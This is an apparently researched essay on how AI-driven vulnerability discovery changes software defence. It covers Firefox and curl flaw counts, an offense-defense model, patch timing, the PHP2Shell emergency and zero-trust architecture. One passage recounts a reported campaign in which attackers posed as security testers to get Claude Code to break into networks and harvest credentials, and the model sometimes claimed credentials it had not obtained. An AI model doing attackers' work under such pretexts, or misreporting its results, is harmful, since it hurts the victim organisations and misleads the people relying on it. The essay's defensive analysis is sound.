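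Mozilla had stopped bundling by October, according to its *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), so the later numbers are more informative. It had also moved to a faster release cycle in September, and releases now come every two weeks, according to OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 161* (2026). The late-September figure in the table comes from Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026) and may still include bundles. The other figures come from eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026), Arghire's *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (2026), and the OpenNET article.

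| Period or release | Security flaws fixed |
|---|---|
| Average month in 2025 | about 21 |
| April 2026, all releases | 423 |
| Firefox 153, 21 July | 60, plus three bundles |
| Firefox 154, 18 August | 54, plus four bundles |
| Late-September release | 76 |
| Firefox 158, 13 October | 77 |
| Firefox 159, 27 October | 167 |
| Firefox 161, 24 November | 110 |

The two main October releases fixed 244 flaws, about 58% of April's total but eleven times the monthly average for 2025. The flaws don't seem to be getting milder. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) lists 108 of the 167 in Firefox 159 (65%) as high-severity, compared with 66% of the 271 in April.

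If the search had removed half of the remaining flaws every month and no new ones had appeared, the monthly count would have fallen from 423 in April to about 7 in October. A fall from 423 to 244 over those six months corresponds to a decline of only 9% a month, and at that rate Firefox would still have had some 2,500 flaws left at the end of October. This is only an illustration, because two months can't establish a trend and the search itself has changed. Better models and wider searches would keep the counts high even as the number of remaining flaws fell. The calculation does show, however, that a finite number of flaws could still take years to remove.

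Reports from outsiders may be a better guide to what attackers could still find, since both start from roughly the same position. In April, outsiders accounted for 41 fixes. In August, four months after its large round of fixes, Mozilla credited outsiders with nearly fifty of the 54 flaws it listed individually. More people are probably looking now, with better tools. Still, outsiders should have been finding far fewer flaws if Mozilla had been close to finding them all.

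Mozilla's engineers wrote in May that they had not yet found all the flaws, and that their searches had mostly covered selected parts of the code. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn against judging security by counts of published flaws, because companies don't have to publish the flaws they find themselves. By that measure, a browser maker that fixed all its flaws without publishing them would look safer than Mozilla.

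### curl, a smaller and cleaner program

The flaws in curl, the data-transfer program, seem closer to running out. Curl has about 176,000 lines of C and more than twenty billion installations. In the eight to ten months before Mythos Preview examined it, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes. Most were for ordinary bugs, but a dozen or more were for vulnerabilities.

The Mythos report of May 2026 added only the minor vulnerability already mentioned. It also listed about twenty bugs with no security consequences, hardly any of them false alarms, and no memory-safety flaws. One would expect this after earlier tools had removed most of the easy flaws.

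However, someone outside the curl project ran that search, and curl's developers had no chance to adjust and repeat it as Mozilla did. Other researchers were still reporting suspected flaws that week. A single search that finds little is weak evidence that a program has few flaws left.

curl is also not a pure example of adaptation. The Mythos report attributed the absence of memory flaws partly to rules built into the code, which limit the size of every growing buffer and check every number that curl reads from outside. These rules prevent whole groups of mistakes, so they are small redesigns. Firefox has some of its own, and Mozilla saw the models fail repeatedly against one of them, a change that froze the internal objects attackers had been tampering with. Searching may empty a program faster if its design already rules out the most common mistakes.

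### Why more searching can help attackers first

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the effects need not cancel out when attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws. In its model, increasing both sides' effort together helps the attacker while effort is low and helps the defender once it is high enough.

They compare the defender to a country building a wall along its border. A wall along half the border achieves little, because the invader walks around it. Doubling the wall's length closes the border, which makes the wall far more than twice as valuable. Similarly, attackers use the software flaws that the defender has missed.

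The model makes three simplifying assumptions. The two sides find flaws independently of each other, no new flaws appear during the search, and each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort until there are none left. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds each with probability *a*, and the defender finds and fixes each with probability *d*. The attacker then finds N·a flaws on average. A share of 1 − d of these remain unfixed, so the attacker can use

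N · a · (1 − d)

flaws. The table works this out for N = 400. In the first three rows the defender is always two and a half times as likely as the attacker to find a given flaw.

| Situation | a | d | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both search a little | 0.02 | 0.05 | 8 | 7.6 |
| Both search ten times as well | 0.2 | 0.5 | 80 | 40 |
| Both search nineteen times as well | 0.38 | 0.95 | 152 | 7.6 |
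| The attacker improves, the defender stops halfway | 0.38 | 0.5 | 152 | 76 |

Between the first row and the second, the attacker finds ten times as many flaws, but the unfixed share only falls from 95% to 50%. The attacker therefore has five times as many usable flaws, even though the defender has improved just as much. Between the second row and the third, the number of flaws the attacker finds roughly doubles, but the unfixed share falls from 50% to 5%. The attacker is back to 7.6 usable flaws, despite finding nineteen times as many flaws as in the first row.

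The second row is also the worst point on this path for the defender. With d = 2.5a, the number of usable flaws is 400a(1 − 2.5a), which is greatest at a = 0.2. As long as the two sides improve in a fixed ratio, the attacker does best when the defender has fixed half of the flaws, whatever that ratio is.

This shows how Weston and Mozilla could both be right. Easier discovery of flaws could make the next year or two more dangerous, as Weston fears, and the years after that safer, as Mozilla hopes. Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that the short-term effect of automated discovery was ambiguous, but that defenders would gain decisively if tools found a large majority of flaws faster than programmers added new ones. The last row of the table shows what happens to a defender who stops searching too early. A company that searched its code once in 2026 and then stopped would be in that position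 as soon as attackers had better models.

### When both sides use similar models

The model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, which is probably too pessimistic about the defender's prospects. If attacker and defender run the same AI system on the same code, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the attacker can't use those the defender has already fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that such overlap favours the defence.

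Overlap can greatly reduce the number of flaws an attacker can use. In the second row of the table, the attacker finds 80 flaws and the defender has fixed half of them, which leaves 40. If overlap raises the fixed share to 80%, only 16 are left, even though the defender has searched no harder. Complete overlap would leave none.

However, defenders have to search before attackers do. Project Glasswing gave selected companies a head start for this reason. Open models lag the best closed ones by several months, which gives a similar head start to anyone who pays for the closed models. Maintainers lose it if they wait for the open models to catch up.

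The Firefox advisories suggest that the overlap between the flaws Mozilla finds and those outsiders find is far from complete, since outsiders kept finding flaws that Mozilla had not yet fixed. Amy Burnett, a researcher at OpenAI, received credit for five of the August flaws and at least six in Firefox 158, mostly in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. Different companies' models may miss different flaws, or Burnett may be a specialist who searches code that Mozilla's pipeline has not yet covered. In either case, a defender would be wise to search with several models.

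### When new code adds new flaws

The assumption that no new flaws appear doesn't hold for Firefox, which now changes every two weeks. Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that new features, suppliers' updates and even security fixes can introduce new vulnerabilities.

The number of flaws in a program under development never reaches zero, but it settles at some level. If programmers add 20 flaws a month and the search removes a tenth of those present each month, the number settles at 200, because a tenth of 200 is 20. If the search removes half each month, it settles at 40. If the programmers then use AI to write twice as much code of the same quality, the number doubles to 80.

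Catching flaws before they enter the program is therefore worthwhile. Mozilla plans to have its pipeline examine every change as it arrives and expects this to work at least as well as searching file by file. curl's developers already use AI to review proposed changes and say it stops some bugs and misses others.

A footnote to Mozilla's optimistic essay warns that as AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to follow, and flaws may become more complicated at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Mozilla's confidence that it can find all the defects depends on Firefox being built from parts that a person can understand. A company that let AI write code no employee could follow would have no such basis for confidence, and its program might contain more flaws while the company found a smaller share of them. Mozilla regards human comprehension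 as essential in critical software such as browsers and operating systems, so even its case for adapting existing defences includes a requirement for how software is designed.

In CSO's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier expects that people will have AI write small programs on demand, such as a spreadsheet for one task, and often delete them afterwards. When the essay appeared in April, such programs were generally full of flaws, because the models wrote insecure code and the people instructing them knew little about security.

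Nobody runs a Mozilla-style search on a program with one user, so *d* is close to zero. A low *a* protects the program. An outsider usually has no copy of the code to study, and a flaw found in it works against one victim instead of millions. If the owner deletes the program, the flaw disappears too. Schneier warns that many of these programs will stay on company networks for years, and that attackers will be able to study any that people upload to shared libraries. The protection also depends on attackers deciding that one-off programs aren't worth examining, which is less certain now that AI agents search exhaustively at little cost.

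If models learn to write code without flaws that are easy to find, defenders will have the advantage in new software. Schneier lists whether models will learn this among the main unknowns, though he notes that AI tools for finding flaws also make it easier to train models to avoid them.

### When nobody fixes what the search finds

In the toy model, *d* is the chance that the defender both finds and fixes a flaw. Mozilla did both, but many projects don't have enough people to do so. In November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, the people who look after a program (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

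Taken at face value, that is a repair rate of about 4%. If the defender in the third row of the table finds 95% of the flaws but fixes only 4% of those, *d* falls from 0.95 to about 0.04. The attacker can then use 146 flaws instead of 7.6, almost as many as if the defender had never searched.

The true repair rate is probably higher. Maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger doesn't yet mark as fixed, and some of the reports must be recent, duplicated or wrong. The reports also don't help attackers as long as they stay private, because an attacker still has to find each flaw independently. But even if maintainers had fixed half of the reported flaws, the attacker in the example would still have about 80 usable flaws, ten times as many as with prompt fixing. For most programs, improving the repair rate would now do more for security than improving the search for flaws.

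If checking each of the 4,866 reports took two hours, the total would be about 9,700 hours, or between five and six years of full-time work for one person. Paying for that time would cost little compared with the $100 million in model credits that Anthropic set aside for Project Glasswing. But people who know each program have to do the checking. Many open-source programs have one or two such people, often volunteers, and anyone new hired to help would first have to learn the code. Mozilla found that even its pipeline did not transfer easily, because what to search and how to handle the results depend on the program.

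AI could do more of the repairs as well. It often suggests a fix when it reports a flaw, but curl's developers found in May that these fixes were usually incomplete. Schneier doubts that models will become as good at fixing flaws as at finding them, since a fix requires broader testing and an understanding of what else the program does. A model can confirm a flaw by making the program crash once, but somebody checking a fix has to be satisfied that everything else still works, including uses that the tests don't cover.

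Maintainers can reduce this burden by requiring a working test case with every AI-generated report, as Mozilla's pipeline does, so that nobody wastes time on a flaw that doesn't exist. Companies that depend on a program can pay its maintainers, or lend them engineers for long enough to learn the code. Anyone running a large search for flaws can include a tested fix with each report and send reports no faster than maintainers can handle them. None of this requires a redesign, but it does require funding for repair as well as discovery.

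Some software has no maintainer. Schneier's examples include internet-connected devices, which often come from companies with no security team and sometimes can't be updated. He imagines networks that repair themselves, with AI agents finding flaws in any program a company uses and fixing them immediately. Today the software's maker usually controls when fixes appear, so customers would need new licence terms before their agents could change the code. Lawmakers and companies would also have to settle who pays when an agent's fix breaks something.

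## Installing fixes before attackers use them

As with NGINX, a published fix also helps attackers, because anyone can compare the program before and after the update. The changed lines show where the flaw was, and an added check suggests what input the old version mishandled. If the source code is secret, attackers can compare the compiled files instead, which used to take a specialist days or weeks. Anthropic says that AI models excel at this mechanical analysis and warns that exploits can appear within hours of a patch.

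### How long attackers and defenders take

Google's threat researchers track the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack on the flaw. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, this average was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means attacks began, on average, before the fix was released.

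A few very early attacks can make this average negative even when most attacks come after the fix. If attackers exploited nine flaws five days after the fix and a tenth 115 days before it, the average would be −7 days. The figure therefore shows that zero-days matter a lot, but it does not measure how quickly attackers turn a published fix into an exploit. Most of the fall also came too early for AI to explain it. In *M-Trends 2026*, which draws on investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, Kutscher (2026) does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

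The best figures on how quickly defenders fix flaws cover those in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports these figures, and CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* puts the sample at more than 13,000 organisations. The security company Qualys supplied some of the data, which *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses further.

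| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from fix to first attack (Google) | −1 day | −7 days (estimate) |
| Median time to fix a KEV flaw completely (Verizon) | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share of KEV flaws fixed completely (Verizon) | 38% | 26% |
| Copies of KEV flaws still open 28 days after listing (Qualys) | 27% | 35% |

Qualys also reports a median of 9 days from detecting a flaw to closing it. Verizon's figure of 43 days is probably longer because Verizon waits until an organisation has fixed the flaw everywhere, while Qualys times each affected machine separately. The 9-day median did not change in 2025, and organisations closed more flaws than ever before. They fell behind because the number of flaws, counted once for each affected machine, rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years.

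Verizon's data end in autumn 2025, before the surge in AI-discovered flaws. Exploited flaws were already the most common way into a network, starting 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, while stolen credentials started 13%. This is compatible with the Black Hat figure on identity and privilege, because an intruder who enters through a flaw often then steals passwords or misuses an administrator's rights.

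### What faster patching achieves

Suppose a company has 1,000 servers with the same flaw and patches them with a half-life of 14 days, so that half of the remaining servers get the fix every two weeks. A quarter would still be open after 28 days, which is somewhat better than the 35% that Qualys measured. Count one *exposed server-day* for each day that an unpatched server spends online while a working exploit exists. If the half-life is *h* days and the exploit appears *T* days after the fix, the total is

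1,000 · (h / ln 2) · 2^(−T/h)

The last factor is the share of servers still unpatched when the exploit appears, and h / ln 2 (about 1.44 times the half-life) is the average time those servers then remain unpatched. If the exploit appears before the fix is released, all 1,000 servers are exposed until the release, and the company must add those days of exposure.

| Exploit appears | Half-life of 14 days | Half-life of 1 day |
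|---|---|---|
| 7 days after the fix | 14,300 | 11 |
| Half a day after the fix | 19,700 | 1,020 |
| 7 days before the fix | 27,200 | 8,400 |

If the exploit arrives on day 0.5 instead of day 7, the slow company's exposure rises by 38%. The increase is modest because most of its servers are still unpatched on day 7. Cutting the half-life to one day then lowers exposure by about 95%, more than offsetting the attackers' gain.

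Faster patching helps most where patching is slow. If an exploit appears after half a day, cutting the patching half-life from 14 days to 7 reduces exposure by about 10,100 server-days, while cutting it from 2 days to 1 reduces it by only about 1,400. A company that already patches daily has less to gain from patching faster. It has also lost most of its old safety margin, because its exposure rises from 11 server-days to 1,020.

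The calculation assumes that attackers reach exposed servers at a steady rate. If they instead attack every server on the internet as soon as they have the exploit, the number still unpatched at that moment matters more. Half a day after the fix, the slow company has 976 unpatched servers and the fast one has 707, a much smaller difference. Fast patching helps most against attackers who need days to work through their targets.

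Another limit is that attacks can begin before a fix exists. In the bottom row they begin a week before, which accounts for 7,000 of the server-days. The formula also assumes that every server eventually gets the fix, but Qualys sees no near-term prospect of one for 9% of copies. If 90 of the 1,000 servers never got it, they alone would add almost 33,000 exposed server-days in a year.

### Deciding what to install first

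Few large organisations can install every fix within a day, so they have to choose which to install first. The KEV catalogue is the obvious place to start, and Anthropic advises treating any listed flaw that attackers can reach over a network as an emergency. But CISA lists a flaw only after somebody has exploited it. In 2025, some organisations fixed 63.7 million copies of flaws before CISA listed them, 30% more than the year before. But the total number of copies grew faster, so the share fixed early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

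For flaws outside the KEV catalogue, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives a daily estimate of the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw anywhere in the world in the next 30 days. Suppose a company has 1,000 open flaws, of which 5 are in the KEV catalogue and another 40 have a probability above 10%. It would fix those 45 first. If the other 955 have an average probability of 0.2%, attackers will probably exploit about two of them somewhere within the month. The estimates are based on past attacks, so they may be too low for flaws that were hard to exploit until AI made it easier.

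An EPSS probability is the same for every company, whether the flaw is in its web shop or on a spare machine. To account for this difference, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with questions about whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers can automate the attack, how much control they would gain, and how much the organisation's work depends on the system. The answers lead to a decision, such as fixing the flaw now, fixing it sooner than usual or waiting for the regular update. A company might fix the flaw in its web shop tonight but leave the spare machine until next month.

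Britain's NCSC recommended SSVC as part of its "patch wave" guidance of 1 May 2026, according to SQ Magazine. The agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, expected AI to expose decades of *technical debt*, the flaws and outdated parts that accumulate when organisations choose quick solutions over lasting ones. Organisations would then have to install a rush of updates across all their software. The agency advises them to update internet-facing systems first, automate updates where possible and prepare for more frequent patching, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Whitehouse also warned that some old technology may no longer be viable. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that the agency wants organisations to update by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems. An automatic update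 could, for example, restart a hospital ventilator at a time the hospital didn't choose.

Even where nobody's life is at risk, administrators often delay fixes that require a restart, because restarting interrupts the service. Where a product supports it, the NCSC therefore recommends *hot patching*, which means replacing the faulty code in memory while the program keeps running. Until a fix is available, administrators can block attacks by using virtual patching or switching off the affected feature.

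A company that fixed all 1,000 of its internet-facing servers just before Anthropic's 24-hour target expired would have 1,000 exposed server-days, about as many as with a one-day half-life. But companies rarely know when an exploit becomes available, because criminals don't announce theirs, so it is safer to count the 24 hours from the release of the fix. Anthropic also advises deciding in advance who may approve an emergency update, because a two-week approval process is itself a security risk. With 1,000 servers, that process could add as many as 14,000 exposed server-days before the first server was fixed.

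### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, had to get a fix to much of the web at once. Researchers had noticed several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody could exploit them and they remained unfixed (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). In 2026 the security company Calif, with some help from AI, developed exploits that let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. Postponing fixes for flaws that look hard to exploit used to be a reasonable way to save work, but in this case it left the web exposed two years later.

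Calif reported the flaws privately. Over several months the PHP Foundation, which looks after the language, arranged for the biggest web hosts to get the fixes before their public release on 21 October. Fast patching is weak against a mass attack that starts as soon as a fix is released. Early access is one way round this, since these hosts could protect their servers before attackers could learn anything from the fixes.

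The details mostly stayed secret, but Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt on 17 October, four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Whittaker thinks some skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

On the day of the release, websites went offline while their operators updated. InfoQ reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell that it had arrived. With an up-to-date inventory, they could have found out in minutes whether they ran PHP. A company needs to know what software it has before automation can help update it.

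Temporary blocking was less useful. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collected the advice circulating that day, including two stopgap settings from the programmer Vincent Schmalbach. One turned off a feature that tracks the progress of uploads. The other refused a common type of upload, which would also have stopped many sites from accepting files. When someone else suggested that the first setting might be enough, the PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard replied that only patching would work. Schmalbach recommended the settings only for the few hours until the fix came out.

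*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attack attempts became widespread soon after the release. Few seem to have succeeded at first. In the last week of October, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria knew of attacks on decoy servers but no breaches, and believed that none of the publicly available exploits worked. Whittaker had seen no wave of mass hacks by 30 October, though much of the internet was still unpatched. That may have changed by 4 November, when *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) referred to an exploit that "ravages servers".

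*PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked in December whether the industry had overreacted. The attempt on 17 October suggests that the danger was real. But the good outcome in October is only partial evidence for fast patching, because the flaws were also very hard to exploit. Nobody can say how much each factor contributed. If the flaws had been easier to exploit, the operators who spent the day looking for PHP on their networks might have been too late.

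On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that reopened the same route. An attacker who controlled the data PHP stores about a visitor's session could again get PHP to run commands, so operators had to patch a second time. Supporters of redesign would ask whether stored session data needs to be able to trigger commands, since removing that ability would deal with similar flaws that nobody has found yet.

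### 1,413 fixes in a month

The wave that the NCSC predicted had arrived by the autumn. Microsoft used to fix around 100 flaws a month, but it fixed nearly 1,000 in September and 1,413 in October. October's total alone was higher than that for the whole of 2020, its previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*; Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*). Microsoft fixed another 1,093 in November, which brought the year's total above 5,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). It credits AI for much of the increase.

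When Microsoft released its October and November fixes, attackers were already using one flaw from each month, together less than 0.1% of the two months' total. That share will presumably rise as attackers study the updates. If it reached the usual 1.4%, attackers would eventually use about 20 of the October flaws.

Installing fixes also takes less work than their number suggests. Microsoft bundles most Windows fixes into one monthly update, so an administrator installs hundreds in one step. Bundling makes prioritising less precise, because administrators can't install one urgent fix and postpone the rest. They can still use KEV and EPSS to decide which machines to update first. Testing is harder to shorten, since an update with ten times as many changes has more ways to break something.

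Breakdowns of this kind are the main drawback of patching faster. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, among others. The Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to hurried patching of flaws found by AI. The government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or that an attack had caused them, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. Hurried patching is therefore the reported cause of only one of these outages, which is too little evidence to show that fast patching does more harm than good.

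A short test reduces this risk with little delay. If the company with 1,000 servers installs each update on 20 of them and watches for four hours before continuing, the delay adds at most 167 server-days of exposure. The test won't reveal every problem, but it should catch an update that stops servers from starting.

### Whether defenders can win the race

Abbasi argues that four years of data show that faster manual patching cannot keep defenders ahead of attackers, and that gradually adding staff or tools will not be enough either. He proposes an automated system that checks which flaws matter on a given network and fixes them without waiting for people. Qualys sells such a system and calls it an architectural shift. But the system leaves the software and the network as they are, so it is an adaptation, though a demanding one. Provos would instead change the infrastructure around the software.

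Verizon calls for "Refinement, not revolution". Attackers only ever use a small share of flaws, so defenders don't have to fix every flaw before attackers can exploit it. In 2025, the median organisation had to fix 16 flaws from the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, up from 11 the year before. That is about one every three weeks, which seems manageable even if AI doubles the number.

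Yet organisations completely fixed only 26% of these flaws, even though CISA had publicly identified them, so choosing which flaws to fix was evidently not the main difficulty. A company may know about all 16 and still have some of them on a forgotten server, in a supplier's product or on a machine that staff are afraid to restart. Automatic updates and a good inventory can remove many of these remaining flaws, so there is still much room to adapt existing defences. However, these measures don't prevent attacks that begin before a fix is released.

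The NCSC also sees a limit to faster patching. In Risky Business' *NCSC’s Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*, Whitehouse argues that organisations will have to expose fewer systems to the internet and make better decisions about architecture. In the PHP emergency, Sanabria rates the many routers and storage devices that run PHP as low-risk as long as untrusted networks can't reach them. If 600 of the 1,000 servers in the example didn't need to be reachable from the internet and the company closed the path to them, its exposure to outsiders would fall by 60% in every row of the table. Even if attacks began a week before the fix, the slow company would go from 27,200 exposed server-days to 10,900 without installing fixes any faster.

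## Containing and detecting an intruder

Closing unnecessary paths leaves intruders fewer ways in, but some will still exploit a flaw before a fix exists or log in with an employee's password. The damage then depends on what they can reach from the first machine and how soon somebody notices them.

### Friction and hard barriers

In its April 2026 guidance, Anthropic ranked defences partly by whether its own teams had seen them hold or weaken. Defences that work by making an attack slow and tedious have weakened. Suppose a login page allows ten guesses an hour for each account. Trying the 10,000 most common passwords on one account would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and most human attackers would give up. An AI agent can keep going, and it can work on 1,000 accounts at once. A hardware security key withstands this attack because no realistic number of guesses will reveal the secret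 inside it.

The table sorts common defences as Anthropic does.

| Defence | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Login codes sent by text message | Friction | An attacker can intercept the code or trick the user into typing it into a fake site |
| Rate limits on login attempts | Friction | They slow guessing down but don't stop it |
| Extra network hops | Friction | Each machine on the way is one more to take over |
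| Services on unusual ports | Friction | A scan of all the ports finds them |
| Hardware-bound credentials | Hard barrier | The secret never leaves the device, so a thief can't copy it and use it elsewhere |
| Expiring tokens | Hard barrier | A token that an intruder finds after it has expired is useless |
| No network path | Hard barrier | The intruder has nothing to connect to |

Measures that slow an attacker down still help a company that monitors its systems, because it is likely to notice six weeks of failed logins. Anthropic also sees a use for dividing the network into segments, which limits the damage and the noise, but only as a backstop.

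### From a stolen laptop to the customer database

Suppose a thief on a train takes a salesperson's unlocked laptop, which is still connected to the company's systems, and wants to copy the customer database.

In a conventional network, a firewall separates the company from the internet, and the machines behind it largely trust each other. The stolen laptop is already behind the firewall. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the US government's standard description of zero trust, calls an attacker's further movement there "unhindered".

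Under zero trust, being on the internal network does not give a user or device access to anything. A program called the *policy engine* decides whether to allow each request, based on the account, the device and the resource. It can also check whether the request fits the account's usual behaviour. An *enforcement point* in front of each resource blocks every connection that the engine has not approved.

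| The thief's next step | Conventional network | Zero trust |
|---|---|---|
| Use the open connection | The laptop can contact every internal server | The laptop reaches only the sales tools, and only until its token expires or staff report the theft |
| Look for the database | A scan finds hundreds of services | The database does not respond to a sales account |
| Collect passwords | A script in a shared folder contains the database password, which nobody has changed for years | Programs use short-lived tokens, so the folder holds nothing that still works |
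| Log in to the database | The database accepts the password from any internal machine | The database accepts only the web shop's own cryptographic identity and two administrators with hardware keys |

The thief can't get around zero trust's restrictions by being patient, but could have got further by stealing the laptop of someone with more access. Rose and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has a human resources employee's credentials and computer, and may still be able to open the employee database. Zero trust therefore makes the accounts with valuable access the main targets. The tool that stores the access rules is also a target, because it shows an intruder which accounts those are.

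An AI system has already done what the middle column describes. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They used it against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, mostly with ordinary open-source tools. Inside a network, it took login certificates from configuration files and tried them on databases and other internal services until it knew which services each certificate gave access to.

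Anthropic reports that Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw, exploit it and explore the surrounding systems, and that the human operators needed only two to ten minutes to review the result. Extracting and sorting a database took two to six hours, with five to twenty minutes of review. The two stages together took three to ten hours, not counting the search for credentials between them. A security team that reads overnight alerts at nine in the morning could easily be too late to stop the theft.

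Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, so the attackers in this campaign had to check its results. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this obstacle has probably shrunk. Defenders were also lucky that the attackers used a service whose owner could see what they were doing and ban their accounts. No provider can do that when attackers run an open model on their own machines.

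At its peak, the operation sustained several requests a second. At three requests a second, an agent that steals a newly issued 15-minute token can send 2,700 requests before it expires. A short lifetime prevents someone who finds the token the next day from using it, but tokens also need narrow permissions to limit what an agent can do before they expire.

### Introducing zero trust in stages

Few companies can build everything in the right-hand column at once. Anthropic calls full zero trust a multi-year programme and suggests starting with an *identity-aware proxy*, a gateway that checks the user and the device before passing a request on to a service. The service itself doesn't have to change, so a company can require hardware keys even for a twenty-year-old accounting program that doesn't support them.

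In the remaining steps that Rose and colleagues describe, the company first lists its users, devices and business processes. It then moves one process to the new rules, preferably one with few users, such as purchasing, and leaves email for later. Staff adjust the rules until they block unauthorised users without obstructing legitimate ones, then move the next process. Most organisations will run the old and new arrangements side by side indefinitely.

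The products for this already exist. In *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, Borchert, Howell and colleagues (2025) describe 19 example networks that NIST and 24 technology providers built from commercially available parts. They intend the guide to help organisations "gradually evolve existing environments". But these are laboratory networks, without forgotten servers or programs that no current employee understands. In a real company, an incomplete inventory quickly causes trouble because the policy engine refuses requests when it has too little information about them. For example, equipment that a department bought without telling anyone may stop working.

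Whether these changes are adaptation or redesign depends on whether the company closes the old path to its programs. If it puts a proxy in front of its accounting program but employees can still connect directly, an intruder can too, and the company has only adapted its defences by adding a better login page. Closing the direct path is a small redesign, even though the program's code stays the same, because stolen passwords alone no longer open the program from an unknown machine. Rose and colleagues expect that moving an existing process to zero trust will require at least a partial redesign of it. The whole programme is therefore a staged replacement with no fixed end. NIST's *Architecture and Builds* describes zero trust as a set of principles for continuous improvement, not a specification that a company can finish complying with.

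It makes sense to finish protecting one valuable system before starting on the next, instead of adding a proxy to a few services everywhere. If three services lead to the customer database, closing two of them achieves little because intruders can use the third, as they can go around the half-built border wall in Garfinkel and Dafoe's comparison. But a half-finished programme can still be useful to the company as a whole, since closing all three services protects the database even if the company has not yet touched its other forty.

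Zero trust also concentrates risk in the policy system, which must approve every connection between resources. An outage there can stop the whole company, and an intruder who controls the system can approve any connection. Rose and colleagues recommend running it in several places and recording every change to its rules.

### When the barrier itself has a flaw

Weston's warning about flaws in security boundaries also applies to policy engines, and a single flaw may let an attacker through even a hard barrier. Mozilla's AI searches of Firefox produced evidence both for and against this.

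Firefox runs some of its own privileged code in JavaScript, where many objects take their behaviour from a shared template called a *prototype*. Changing the prototype changes every object that relies on it. Researchers had reported several ways to escape Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes in the parent process, the part of the browser with wide access to the computer. Mozilla froze the prototypes by default, so that code could no longer alter them, instead of fixing the reported flaws one by one. This change defeated many of the models' escape attempts and blocked routes that nobody had reported individually.

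The AI did better against RLBox, which confines libraries that Firefox takes from other developers. Firefox doesn't trust any value from such a library until checking code has verified it. The AI found a gap in the checks and used it to escape. This was not an isolated case, since at least five of the twelve bug reports that Mozilla published as examples involve crossing a sandbox boundary. Mozilla chose the examples somewhat arbitrarily, so the proportion can't be used to estimate how common such bugs are.

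The results may differ because freezing removes an ability altogether, while RLBox has to let values through and judge each one correctly. One success and one failure are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason to ask how much code must be correct for a given barrier to hold. For example, separating two machines with a firewall rule relies on the firewall's software, while having no cable between them relies on no code.

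Placing several boundaries in an intruder's way helps, but their combined protection depends heavily on the strength of each. Suppose an intruder has to cross three independent boundaries and has a 20% chance of getting through each. The chance of crossing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If AI raises each chance to 60%, the total becomes 0.6³, or about 22%. Tripling the chance at each boundary therefore makes the intruder 27 times as likely to cross all three. Defences that bring each chance back to 20% would restore the original protection. However, if all three boundaries run the same software, one flaw may open them all, and the second and third add little.

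### Ten real events in a million

An intruder who gets through a barrier may leave traces, such as a login at an odd hour or a laptop contacting servers it has never used. These traces are hard to pick out because ordinary work produces far more that look similar.

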